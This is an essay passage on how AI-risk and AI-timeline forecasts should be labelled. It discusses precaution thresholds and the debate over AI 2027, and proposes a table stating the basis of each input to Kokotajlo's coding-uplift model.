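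The example assumes that the action always works. If it prevented the loss only half the time, the threshold would double to 10%. RAND notes that forecasts often fail to help decision-makers because knowing that a disaster has a 20% chance of happening does not show how much a policy would reduce that chance. It recommends forecasting what would happen under different policies.

The threshold is also hard to apply when the possible loss is very large. If the loss were 20 million instead of 20, the threshold would be one in 20 million, and no one can tell whether an AI risk is above or below that. Anyone could then justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply is reasonable if the estimate is 10%, but it makes the decision depend on the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor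 distrust.

### Labels that both sides could accept

Even the critics mostly accept publication, so the remaining dispute is largely about presentation. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence. Alexander thinks readers who want to know how much evidence a probability is based on should ask. A good label would include this information, so they wouldn't need to.

Some labels on uncalibrated forecasts would be misleading. When a reader suggested marking the graphs in the *AI 2027* forecast "for illustrative purposes only", Lifland said this would be too strong, because he gave the model substantial weight in his own forecast. He was also reluctant to add a prominent warning that many inputs were judgements, since people outside his community might then dismiss the model as useless. He admitted this could be motivated reasoning.

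A plain statement of where the numbers came from should be easier for both sides to accept. It would give the source of each input, separate the model's output from the forecaster's own judgement, and say what anyone has tested. For Kokotajlo's version of the three-parameter uplift model, the label could look like this:

| Item | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Present coding uplift | 2 | Judgement, after considering a trial (1.04 to 1.2), a private estimate (1.7) and a staff survey (4) |
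| Doubling time | 5 months | Two staff surveys that are not directly comparable, lengthened by judgement |
| Threshold for Automated Coder | 20 | Judgement, with no measurement available |
| Model's output | May 2028 | Calculated from the three inputs |
| Kokotajlo's own median | November 2027 | The full AI Futures Model, adjusted by judgement, assuming development at full speed |
| Tests | None yet | The first proposed check of the uplift forecast is in February 2027 |

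A sceptic could reject the threshold of 20 and still agree that the label is accurate. The label would also stop readers from mistaking the simple model's date for Kokotajlo's forecast, which is six months earlier. It should appear on the chart itself, so that anyone who copies the chart also copies the label.
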